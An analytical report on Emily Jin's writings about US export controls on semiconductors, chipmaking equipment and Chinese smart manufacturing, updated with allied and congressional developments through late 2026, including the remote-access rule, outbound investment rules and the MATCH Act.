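# Emily Jin on US Export Controls on Semiconductors and AI Chips to China

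## Emily Jin's work and the controls it discusses

Emily Jin is an analyst of China's economy and technology policy who has written about US export controls on semiconductors. An export control is a government rule that bans the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to certain buyers or countries, or requires a licence for it. Since 2018 the United States has tightened such rules to keep China from getting advanced chips and the machines that make them. Jin's three main texts on the subject, written between September 2022 and February 2025, discuss the controls as part of a larger topic, Chinese industrial policy. None is a full study of the rules on AI chips. The texts are valuable mostly because she draws on Chinese documents, which she reads in the original.

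### Career and writings

Jin worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, as a research assistant and then a research associate in its Energy, Economics, and Security Program. Her CNAS author page, *Emily Jin*, lists earlier jobs at the Export-Import Bank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls. It also lists a master's degree in international economics and China studies from Johns Hopkins and native fluency in Mandarin. After CNAS, she became a senior China analyst at the data company Datenna. She has since left Datenna, and The Asia Group's staff biography, *Emily Jin*, lists her as a senior associate in the consultancy's China practice.

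Much of Jin's other work is about money. The recent pieces on her CNAS page cover the renminbi's use in evading sanctions, Chinese fears of a US debt default and the Belt and Road programme. Her testimony to Congress in September 2022 (Jin 2022, in *Under the Radar*) was about payment systems. Several other analysts named Emily, whose positions are not Jin's, write on chip controls. They include Emily Kilcrease of CNAS and Emily Benson, who co-wrote a CSIS study of the equipment deal with Japan and the Netherlands.

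Jin's earliest text on technology controls, *Smart Manufacturing* (2022), appeared on 6 September 2022 on Lawfare, a site on law and national security. In it, she urged Washington to limit how much US firms help Chinese factories upgrade. On 13 March 2023, the newsletter ChinaTalk ran a guest commentary, *China's Chip Industry Dismayed by Multilateral Export Controls*, in which Jin compared the Chinese and English versions of a protest by the China Semiconductor Industry Association (CSIA), the main trade body of China's chip firms. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, published the latest and longest of the three, *A Policymaker's Guide to China's Technology Security Strategy* (2025), on 18 February 2025. The guide places foreign controls among the obstacles to Beijing's technology plans. ITIF's *Publications* list has no other piece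 by her.

Jin also translated a section on technology security from a Communist Party handbook of April 2022. The Center for Strategic Translation, which puts Chinese political documents into English, published her translation in January 2025 as *Safeguard Technological Security*. The section comes from chapter seven, although the publication's citation line gives chapter six. Two central party offices wrote the handbook six months before the most important of the US chip rules. It lists high-end chips among the "choke point" technologies that China must master, along with industrial software, crop seeds and scientific instruments.

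### Chips and the machines that make them

Training a large AI model means repeating simple arithmetic an enormous number of times on a lot of data. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do many of these calculations at once, and developers connect thousands of them to train a single model. The chips also have to exchange results and fetch data quickly, which depends on the links between them and on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast kind of memory stacked close to the processor. The American company Nvidia is the leading designer of these GPUs.

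Controls on chips limit the computing power that Chinese companies can buy, while controls on chipmaking equipment limit what Chinese factories can produce. A ban on chip sales takes effect immediately, but it also gives Chinese buyers a reason to look for domestic suppliers. Equipment restrictions are meant to keep those suppliers from catching up, but they take longer to work because Chinese factories can keep using the machines they already have.

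Jin's writing on semiconductors is almost entirely about equipment. The protest she analyses in ChinaTalk was against equipment restrictions, and the chip passages of the ITIF report are largely about lithography machines and their upkeep. In that report's discussion of AI, she writes about data, research output and companies such as DeepSeek, but not about which chips those companies may buy.

Chipmaking equipment gives governments leverage because so few firms make it. A chip factory lays down thin films of material, prints a pattern on them, etches the pattern into them and repeats the cycle. Printing, or lithography, is the hardest step to replace. The immersion version of deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography puts a film of water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image, and a factory can make fairly advanced chips with it by exposing the same layer several times. Extreme ultraviolet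 (EUV) machines use light of a much shorter wavelength and print finer patterns with fewer exposures. The Dutch company ASML supplies the leading machines of both types. Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are strong in other steps, and two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, sell much of the software used to design chips. A production line needs all of its steps, so an indispensable tool is what people in this field call a chokepoint, because a government with authority over its maker can hold up the whole line.

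US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014, the year Beijing launched its national semiconductor policy, to $6.8 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Washington could not act alone for long, because if only American firms have to stop selling, foreign competitors can take over their orders, which is known as backfilling. An article that CNAS (2023) promoted three months after the October 2022 rules warned of this and added that US chokepoints would weaken over time. The trilateral controls, which the United States, Japan and the Netherlands agreed in early 2023, were an attempt to prevent backfilling.

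The American rules are in the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security, a Commerce Department agency, writes and administers. According to the department's *China Country Commercial Guide*, the regulations cover less sensitive military goods and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The bureau can require a licence for a particular item, for a destination, or for a named buyer on its Entity List. Under the foreign direct product rule, a factory outside the United States may also need American permission for a sale because it used American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 the bureau applied this rule to the Chinese company Huawei, so that a chip plant anywhere in the world using US tools came under US controls when it produced for Huawei.

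### US policy from 2018 to Jin's last text

In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that had broken the terms of a sanctions settlement. ZTE depended so heavily on American parts that it stopped its main operations within weeks. Washington lifted the ban that July in return for a large fine and new management. Jin mentions the case briefly in the ITIF report, as a warning that prompted Chinese policymakers to work on building a stronger domestic chip sector.

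For the next few years the first Trump administration mostly targeted individual firms, adding Huawei to the Entity List and later SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The controls of 7 October 2022 were much broader because they applied to China as a whole. The bureau restricted sales to China of AI chips above set performance levels and of the equipment for making advanced chips. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* describes the aim as preventing China from obtaining high-end chips, equipment and know-how. Jin's Lawfare article had come out a month earlier, so its recommendations were not a response to these rules.

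A performance limit gives chipmakers a reason to design products that fall just below it. The 2022 limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made the A800, a version of its A100 with that speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. It made a similar variant of the newer H100, the H800, which DeepSeek used for its language model. On 17 October 2023 the bureau closed this gap by using two different metrics. Total processing performance (TPP) is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles, and performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has fewer processing cores but fast memory, making it better suited to running a finished model than to training a new one.

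On 2 December 2024, the administration then restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to all of China and expanded the list of controlled equipment, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. It also added 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List and extended the foreign direct product rule, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, brought South Korean firms operating in China under the controls.

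In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended the controls further with the AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025, which divided the world into three groups. Eighteen partner countries could buy advanced chips freely, most others faced a ceiling on total computing power, and applicants for sales to China, Russia or North Korea could expect a refusal. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and are needed to run it.

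Jin's ITIF report followed a month later. In it, she names the controls on ZTE, the semiconductor controls of 2022 and 2023, and Dutch and Japanese measures up to January 2025.

### Developments since February 2025

The report appeared less than a month into Donald Trump's second term, before the new administration had taken any measures on chips. Those measures have both tightened and loosened controls. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, and in August it approved the sales on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a statute bars the bureau from charging fees for export licences, either of which might affect the arrangement. The government also imposed a licence requirement on chip design software in May, which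 the bureau withdrew in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to US firms. The administration was now using controls in trade bargaining, though earlier administrations had presented them as a matter of national security.

In January 2026 the administration opened a path for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. This was a larger concession than allowing sales of the H20, a chip cut down for the Chinese market, because the H200 is a standard product with processing power well above the limits set in 2023. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) compared the decision with growing interest in Congress in restricting China's access to chips through the cloud, and found mixed signals about what Washington was trying to accomplish.

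Cloud access was a gap in the controls. A Chinese company could train a model by renting time on chips in a Malaysian data centre, without any hardware entering China. ABC News (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, and that investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

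The Commerce Department filed a rule on remote access the following week, on 16 November. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) quotes a more specific passage from the rule, according to which the restrictions should make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

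The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes how the rule works. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is equivalent to roughly 750 H100 chips, a small cluster by frontier AI standards. Data centres that share their workload over a network count together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across linked sites. Centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce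 Department sees a high risk of diversion, though it exempts sales to qualifying companies with American headquarters. Finally, it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. The administration had declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule since May 2025.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, but as of December the position is still provisional. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and the 90 days for existing data centres run out in mid-February. The ban on selling China the most advanced American AI chips remains, and Congress may add to it. When ABC News reported on the rule, the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under the export control law, and senators had proposed reviewing licences for chip sales to China and having the department track where chips end up. Another Senate proposal covers the equipment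 that Jin wrote about in 2023 and 2025. It would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on what Chinese chipmakers can buy.

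## The 2022 article: which technology the United States should withhold

Jin's Lawfare article is about Chinese factories in general and barely mentions chips. She asks how far American companies should help China automate its industry. She argues that Washington should withhold technology and money where the military risk is greatest and let much of the other business continue. She never uses the term "export control" or mentions the Bureau of Industry and Security, and she says more about which technology to withhold than about the legal means of withholding it.

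### Why factories matter

The Communist Party made smart manufacturing an official priority in 2015 as part of Made in China 2025, a plan for moving into higher-value industry. Smart manufacturing uses robots, software and data to run factory production. In 2021 eight government departments issued a joint plan to develop it. Jin says the near-term goal is to acquire the technology and the larger goal is to depend less on foreign inputs.

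Jin treats this as strategic because a country's strength depends on its ordinary production as well as its most advanced inventions. Better factories would raise productivity across the Chinese economy and make technical breakthroughs more likely, and Chinese firms could then take over the most profitable parts of manufacturing supply chains. China also has domestic reasons to automate. Its working-age population could shrink by two-thirds by the end of the century, and Southeast Asia and East Africa now offer cheaper labour. Jin adds that foreign technology controls are speeding up the push for self-reliance. She does not mention this obvious drawback again when she recommends further limits.

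Others in Washington have since made similar arguments. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, Tobin (2025) argued that control over manufacturing processes shapes how technologies evolve and which innovations can scale. The commission's report *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025) likens China's industrial base to roads and bridges, a public good for the whole state. The premise is plausible but too broad to settle policy. If almost any improvement to a factory has strategic value, a government still needs another way to decide which improvements to withhold.

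Jin's main example is robotics, where China spent heavily but still depended on foreign suppliers. State subsidies rose from 4.6 billion RMB in 2015 to 15.4 billion RMB (about $2.2 billion) in 2019. By 2020 China had 246 robots for every 10,000 workers, roughly twice the world average she cites, and the government wanted to double that density by 2025. But over 70% of the industrial robots China acquired in 2020 came from foreign suppliers. Jin expected this dependence to last in the short term, but she read the official plans as a clear statement that Beijing meant to end it.

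### The two-part recommendation

In the defensive part of her strategy, Jin wants the government to investigate American companies' involvement in Chinese smart manufacturing. It would then limit transfers of technology and capital in the areas where security risks are most concentrated, such as advanced robots with military uses.

Jin considers investment review the most straightforward tool. Her example is Ekso Bionics, an American maker of exoskeletons (wearable powered frames). In May 2020 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body, made the company withdraw from joint ventures with Chinese partners. Jin thinks the committee had a strong case because the ventures could have given China technology for combat exoskeletons. She wants the government to review joint ventures much more often and expects American industry to resist.

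CFIUS is poorly suited to this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), it reviews a small subset of investments coming into the United States, mostly mergers and acquisitions that could give a foreigner control of an American business. That does not include an American robot maker building a plant in China with its own money. Congress considered regulating outbound investment in 2018, but diluted or dropped those provisions, partly under pressure from business. Regular review of American ventures in China would therefore have needed new legal authority, which Jin's article does not discuss.

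The proactive part is a programme for American industry. Jin praises the science half of the CHIPS and Science Act, the $280 billion law of August 2022, for its spending on research and the technical workforce. She also wants the country to raise its energy productivity, since automated production uses a lot of power. The two parts depend on each other because if Washington asks leading companies to give up business in China, it has to offer them something at home.

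Jin proposes that two Commerce Department bodies, the Office of Industry and Analysis and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, analyse the sector and coordinate strategy. They could also conduct the review of American firms in China and use it to decide how much control was necessary. The Smart Manufacturing Institute, a public-private partnership, would lead the public discussion, and networks such as Manufacturing USA would help companies find alternatives to the Chinese market.

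### Backfilling

Jin warns against indiscriminately cutting American firms off from China. The sector is fragmented and competitive, so other multinationals would probably take over the business that American firms gave up. She sees a case for letting US companies with "trailing-edge" technology stay, since selling older equipment does not necessarily endanger national security.

Her appendix supports the warning. It lists ten examples of foreign involvement in Chinese smart manufacturing since 2015. The only American company among them is General Electric, which agreed in 2016 to help Huawei analyse industrial data. The other foreign companies are Japanese, German, Swiss and Dutch. Fanuc of Japan, the largest supplier of industrial robots in China, had 12% of the market in 2019. No limit on American firms could have prevented the Chinese appliance maker Midea from buying the German robot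 company KUKA for $5 billion.

The same evidence weakens the limits Jin does propose. If a Japanese or German firm makes comparable robots, a ban on American sales of advanced robots fails for the same reason as a general ban. Jin relies on military usefulness as her criterion, which is a reason to want to withhold a technology but does not show that the United States can. *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2*, from ITIF, the think tank that later published her 2025 report, proposes a stricter test. It argues that the Commerce Department should impose a control only when it is certain that China cannot get similar technology at home or from another country. The other remedy is for allies to adopt the same limits, but Jin's article has no plan for that, and its recommendations are all for the US government.

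Chipmaking equipment has since provided the best evidence on backfilling. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official who favours tighter controls, gave Congress the main figures in November 2025. McGuire (2025) reports in *Protecting the Foundation* that a House investigation found that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese entities to which American firms could not freely sell. Their total revenue from China grew by only 50% over the same period, so the growth was concentrated among restricted customers.

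Not all of those sales were backfilling in the strict sense of replacing American sales. No American company makes the immersion DUV machines that Chinese chipmakers were buying in bulk from ASML, so those purchases show a gap in the allied rules but did not replace American sales. China bought 90 of the machines in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Tokyo Electron's sales are closer to what Jin had in mind, because the company competes directly with American toolmakers in etching and film deposition. The combined figure does not show how much each company sold.

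Evidence of lost American sales is mixed too. CSIS warned in its early assessment that losing market share in China would leave US firms with less revenue for research. Yet by McGuire's figures, the three leading American toolmakers sold over $20 billion of equipment to China in 2024, more than ASML and Tokyo Electron combined. That was over half of the $38 billion total reported in Reuters' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025). American companies had lost particular customers while the Chinese market as a whole boomed. Some had kept even those customers, because until December 2024 their overseas subsidiaries could still sell certain tools to Chinese factories on the Entity List. The losses were clearer in sales to Huawei, where ITIF estimates that American technology firms, including chipmakers, lost more than $33 billion between 2021 and 2024.

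Supporters of equipment controls reply that backfilling is much harder when only a few companies supply a technology. McGuire points out that five companies hold 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking equipment, and that a Chinese factory using only domestic tools could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, which reached the market in 2004. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* opposes cutting American chip designers off from China but accepts part of the case for equipment controls, crediting the Biden administration with getting Japan and the Netherlands to restrict the most advanced machines.

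This reply is convincing for lithography but much less so for factory robots, where the largest supplier had an eighth of the market. It also depends on governments acting together, since two of the five toolmakers are outside the United States. The US government has some power over them, because their advanced tools contain parts that only American firms make. However, when it extended the foreign direct product rule in December 2024, it exempted 33 allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.

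### Rules on outbound investment

Limits on capital have come closer to becoming law than any of Jin's other 2022 proposals. President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI in August 2023, and the Treasury Department's rules took effect on 2 January 2025. They cover joint ventures and newly built plants as well as purchases of shares in private companies. Investors must notify the Treasury of some deals and are barred from others. The rules do not include case-by-case review like that of CFIUS. Some members of Congress had proposed such a review, nicknamed "reverse CFIUS", which would have been closer to Jin's idea of reviewing ventures individually.

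The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) counts about 100 notifications in the first 21 months. These notifications give the government some of the information Jin wanted it to collect, though only for deals in semiconductors and AI. Enforcement has been light so far. *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) reports that the first penalty went to Amidi, an American company that failed to notify Treasury when a Chinese fund it controlled invested about $92,000 in Noematrix, a Shanghai developer of AI and robotics.

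In December 2025 Congress put the programme into law for seven years and extended it to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The Treasury proposed broader rules on 22 October 2026. Existing rules ban investment in a Chinese AI developer only if its system has certain uses or took more than a set amount of computing power to train. The proposal would ban investment in companies that develop any AI system and add biotechnology to the list of sectors, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) explains that the proposal would not apply to investments of $50,000 or less or to most purchases of listed shares. The Treasury is taking comments until 7 December and must issue a final rule by 13 March 2027.

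The proposal would bring factory technology into the programme. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* notes that the proposal's definition of an AI system includes industrial and humanoid robots that run on a model. An American company could still sell robots to China, subject to export controls, but could not set up a joint venture with a Chinese developer of such robots. Jin had suggested sparing older technology and concentrating on military risk, but a flat ban on investment in AI developers does neither.

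Jin's objection to indiscriminate limits has come up again in this debate. American business groups told policymakers that foreign firms could take over American companies' share of the Chinese market. Rhodium Group sees a similar concern in biotechnology, where European drug companies could keep investing in Chinese research after American ones had to stop. It expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt matching rules. The 2025 law already directs the government to coordinate with other countries, a step Jin's article does not include.

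The US government has acted less on her call for agencies to take the lead at home, at least in robotics. The International Federation of Robotics reported in 2026 that the American trade group A3 was still asking lawmakers for a federal robotics office and a national commission to coordinate policy.

### Chinese robots since 2020

According to IFR's figures, China has quickly reduced the dependence on foreign robots that Jin described. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* puts Chinese suppliers' share of the country's industrial robot installations in 2020 at 30%, which fits Jin's figure of over 70% for foreign suppliers. The Chinese share rose to 47% in 2023 and 57% in 2024. IFR (2025) reported that 2024 was the first year Chinese suppliers outsold foreign ones in China.

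Chinese suppliers' share then slipped to 55% in 2025. That year China installed 354,000 industrial robots, 59% of the world total, according to IFR's latest survey, as reported in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Chinese suppliers provided 195,000 of them, up 15% from the year before, and foreign suppliers about 159,000, up 27%. Foreign robot makers no longer dominate the Chinese market, but they still have a large share of it. Jin's appendix lists several foreign companies with plants in China, so some of their robots are not imports.

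Jin's density figure is harder to update. Her article gives China 246 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2020. IFR now reports only 166, against 307 for the United States, even though the number of robots in Chinese factories doubled to two million between 2021 and 2024. The newer figure implies about 120 million manufacturing workers. The older one implies about 41 million at most, because China had fewer than a million robots in 2020. The workforce cannot have tripled in four years, so the two figures must be based on different counts of workers. On the newer count, Chinese industry was much less automated in 2020 than her article suggests.

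The change in market share also affects Jin's 2022 argument about backfilling, in which she expected other multinationals to replace American firms that left China. By 2024 Chinese suppliers had 85% of robot installations in the metal and machinery industry and 59% in electronics, so in those industries Chinese firms would now be more likely to replace them. Ordinary industrial robots would therefore fail ITIF's test even if Japan and Europe agreed to every American restriction.

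## The 2023 commentary: how China's chip industry answered allied controls

Jin's 2022 article had no plan for getting allies to cooperate. Less than five months later, in late January 2023, the press reported a deal in which Japan and the Netherlands would join the United States in restricting exports of chipmaking equipment to China. CSIA published a protest on 15 February. The Dutch government announced its restrictions on 8 March, and Jin's ChinaTalk commentary followed five days later. In it, she tries to work out from the wording of the protest how China's chip industry meant to respond, and she hardly discusses the controls themselves.

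### Two versions of one protest

CSIA's statement had fewer than 800 Chinese characters and came with an English version that the association called a "suggested translation". Jin set each Chinese paragraph beside CSIA's English and her own closer translation. She found two omissions and one bad mistranslation, and she argued that together they made CSIA look calmer to foreigners than to Chinese readers.

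The first omission from the English version is in a passage on why chips matter, where CSIA's Chinese text calls them "the precondition for mankind to close the digital divide". Jin finds this omission curious and guesses that CSIA wanted to seem unflappable. The second comes just before an appeal for cooperation with foreign companies and researchers, where the Chinese text claims that China's chip market "has always maintained open cooperation". Jin suggests that China may not really see itself as open, or may want openness only on its own terms. She points out that China has forced foreign firms into joint ventures and pressed them to move production there.

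Jin's best evidence is CSIA's mistranslation of its own statement. In Chinese, CSIA warned that any "man-made" act that tears apart the global industrial system would do immeasurable harm to people's lives and development everywhere. In English, it described a milder harm, limited to the industry, warning that "inappropriate intervention by government and authorities can cause disruption to our industry".

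Jin infers that CSIA was rallying Chinese firms against countries that control chokepoint technologies while telling foreign governments and trade bodies, including the American Semiconductor Industry Association, that China wanted an open industry. She concedes that the English is "broadly sufficient" and that CSIA may just have been sloppy, but she thinks the differences are too large to be a matter of word choice.

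### Problems with the inference

Much of CSIA's English is forceful. It protests against "destroying" the global semiconductor ecology, where Jin's version has the weaker "damages", though the Chinese verb can mean either. It also objects to interference in free trade and to an attempt to shut China out of the market. Even the mistranslated sentence is blunter than the Chinese in one respect, since it blames "government and authorities". The Chinese has only "man-made", and Jin explains in a footnote that this apparently means government policy. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, called the protest "strongly worded" at the time, though its report linked to the Chinese text.

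The two omissions fit her theory poorly. A trade body trying to reassure foreigners had good reason to keep a line about China's openness and another about closing the digital divide. CSIA's English version also omits the word "open" where the Chinese text calls "open cooperation" the best way to create value. Perhaps CSIA expected foreigners to dismiss the claim of openness, but then the English was less reassuring than the Chinese on the point that Jin thinks CSIA wanted to convey.

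CSIA's English is softer than its Chinese in several places that Jin does not count, and these differences support her argument. In Chinese, CSIA says the controls would do "immeasurable" damage to the world's industry and economy, while the English has only "detriment to the global economy". CSIA also calls on member companies in Chinese to "resolutely defend" the stability of the global industrial chain, but in English asks them to "maintain" it. The English is also clumsy, with a reference to excluding "China's semiconductor" from the market and another sentence that is ungrammatical. A hurried translator could have produced both the softer wording and the errors.

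A more basic problem is that the Chinese text already contains both messages. CSIA tells its members to unite and adapt, and also asks the Chinese government to support foreign companies that stand up for globalisation. It does not tell Chinese firms to replace their foreign suppliers in either version. Jin reads the Chinese as a call for the domestic industry "to get its act together", but that reading depends mostly on the closing appeal to members, which is also in the English. CSIA may have intended to send two different messages, but the translation does not prove that it did.

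### From one trade body to a national strategy

Jin is more confident in her 2025 ITIF report. She repeats the comparison without mentioning that the translation may have been sloppy, and treats the difference between the two versions as a sign of China's "dual approach" of urging domestic firms to catch up while keeping access to foreign technology. She also describes the English version as a call for continued foreign investment, though neither version mentions investment.

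One of her endnotes gives better evidence for the dual approach. It quotes the party handbook she translated, which says that China must not innovate behind closed doors, and that the more blockades and suppression it faces, "the less we can afford to close ourselves off". The handbook calls for China to join global innovation networks more actively and use open cooperation to improve its own abilities. The party was telling its own members, in Chinese, that openness is a means to self-reliance. If that is the doctrine, an appeal for cooperation and an appeal to domestic firms are parts of the same policy, and the case for a dual approach doesn't depend on finding a hidden message in a translation. The handbook predates the October 2022 controls, so the party did not adopt this view in response to them.

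On 3 December 2024, the day after the Biden administration announced new controls, four Chinese industry associations issued statements in response. *Four Chinese Industry Associations Issue Statements Condemning U.S. Sanctions* (2024), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contains English translations. All four encouraged Chinese companies to reconsider buying American chips and equipment and look for other suppliers. CSIA, one of the four, called American chips "no longer safe and reliable", but it also promised to "always adhere to open cooperation" and invited companies in other countries to become reliable suppliers.

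CSIA had changed its tactics as well as its tone. In 2023 it had protested against three governments. Now it criticised only Washington and offered business to everyone else, which gave allied companies a reason to resist American pressure. CSET translated the statements itself, so they are not evidence of whether CSIA was still softening its English versions. CSET takes the coordinated statements to reflect the leadership's concerns because the Communist Party controls all of the country's industry associations. Jin's argument needs that step, but she had only one association's protest, which is a riskier basis for attributing a strategy to "China".

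### The Dutch and Japanese measures

Jin writes much less about the allied controls than about the reaction to them. In 2023 she called the Dutch announcement, which covered advanced immersion DUV machines, the first concrete move under the deal. An endnote in her ITIF report gives the date of that announcement and of the Japanese rules on chipmaking equipment, which took effect on 23 July 2023. She does not compare either country's list with the American one.

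Jin gives most weight to a later Dutch decision. In August 2024 the Netherlands moved to require licences for ASML's maintenance of two immersion DUV models in China, the 1970i and the 1980i. Jin thinks this could significantly hinder China's development of advanced chips. Her judgement is reasonable, because limiting servicing also affects machines that Chinese factories already own, which need repairs, calibration and software updates to keep printing accurately. But the effect depends on how many licences the Dutch government grants, which Jin does not discuss.

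Jin mentions Japan's January 2025 expansion of its chip controls in one sentence, in a list of signs that other countries were growing tougher on China. The only detail she gives is that it included items useful for quantum computing. She says little about Japan, given that its toolmakers compete most directly with American ones.

### The case for allied controls, and a Cold War warning

Emily Kilcrease, then Jin's colleague at CNAS, paid more attention to whether the allies' rules would match. In *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023), published a few weeks before the deal, she called the October 2022 controls a gamble because Washington had imposed them without any other country's support. She wanted officials to align with other producer countries first on the most important chokepoints and wherever foreign suppliers were most likely to replace American ones.

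Two and a half years later, Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, judged the deal a political success. Three governments had imposed joint controls in peacetime, outside any multilateral regime, to deal with a problem specific to China. She credited persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations and the goodwill the Biden administration had built with allies, partly by working with them on sanctions against Russia. She also called the deal "a single tactical victory". She noted that Japan and the Netherlands never copied some American rules, such as the ban on a country's citizens working in advanced Chinese chip factories.

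*Hard Then, Harder Now*, which the political scientist Michael Mastanduno co-wrote, is more pessimistic about how long such cooperation can last. It compares today's controls with CoCom, the committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan kept military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. CoCom's restrictions spread well beyond the military goods that members had agreed to withhold, and in the 1970s members won thousands of exceptions a year. The best-known breach came to light in 1987, when American intelligence analysts found that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets the milling machines to make them. Toshiba had refused at first but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

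This was backfilling among countries that had all agreed to the same rules. Frustrated by weak enforcement, Washington then applied its own controls to allied companies, which caused crises in its alliances. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that conditions are worse today. China trades far more with American allies than the Soviet Union did and threatens them less directly, and its companies are better at absorbing foreign technology. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 participating countries, including Russia, and lets each approve its own exports.

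The comparison is less discouraging for chipmaking equipment than for controls in general. CoCom had to police computers, telecoms gear, metalworking machines and many other goods from a large group of countries. Chipmaking tools have so few makers that far fewer governments have to agree. But the Cold War precedent has been a good guide to alliance politics, because Congress turned to the same remedy in 2026.

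### How far the allies agree in late 2026

Republicans and Democrats introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, in the House on 2 April. According to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), its purpose is to stop adversaries from buying chokepoint equipment they cannot build themselves, whether from the United States or its partners. This aim resembles ITIF's test for a useful control, except that Congress would create the missing condition, allied agreement, by pressuring allies.

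The April text gives the administration 150 days to persuade allied supplier countries to adopt two sets of rules. The first bans selling covered equipment anywhere in China, except to existing foreign-owned factories. The second bans supplying or servicing particular Chinese facilities, including those of Huawei and Chinese toolmakers. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was already taking concrete steps. After that, the United States would claim jurisdiction over the holdout countries' exports, either directly or through the American components in their machines. The government could lift these controls for a country that adopted matching rules and would have to restore them if the country backed out. The law would expire after five years.

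The bill also shows where Congress thinks the allied rules fall short. It covers every immersion DUV machine "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics" (overlay is how precisely a machine lines up one layer of a chip with the next). The three governments have agreed to restrict the most advanced tools, but Chinese chipmakers could still buy immersion machines in bulk. The bill would also end the exemption that Japan and the Netherlands received in December 2024.

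The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills that members of his committee want in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the MATCH Act is one of three such bills and that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach them. Negotiators have softened the MATCH Act's servicing provision. ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China, whereas the April text set a policy of refusing permission. Congress has not yet passed the defence bill.

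The Dutch government strongly opposes the bill, which Prime Minister Rob Jetten called "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). People's Daily Online is a Chinese state outlet with an interest in publicising the quarrel, but the opposition is real and extends beyond the Netherlands. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, insisted afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer coordination through dialogue.

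Šefčovič also defended Europe's controls as effective, with "no leakage", as Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reported. His claim is compatible with the House investigation's findings on ASML and Tokyo Electron, because Dutch or Japanese rules can allow a sale that American rules forbid. The two sides disagree about what the rules should cover, and stricter European enforcement would not resolve that disagreement.

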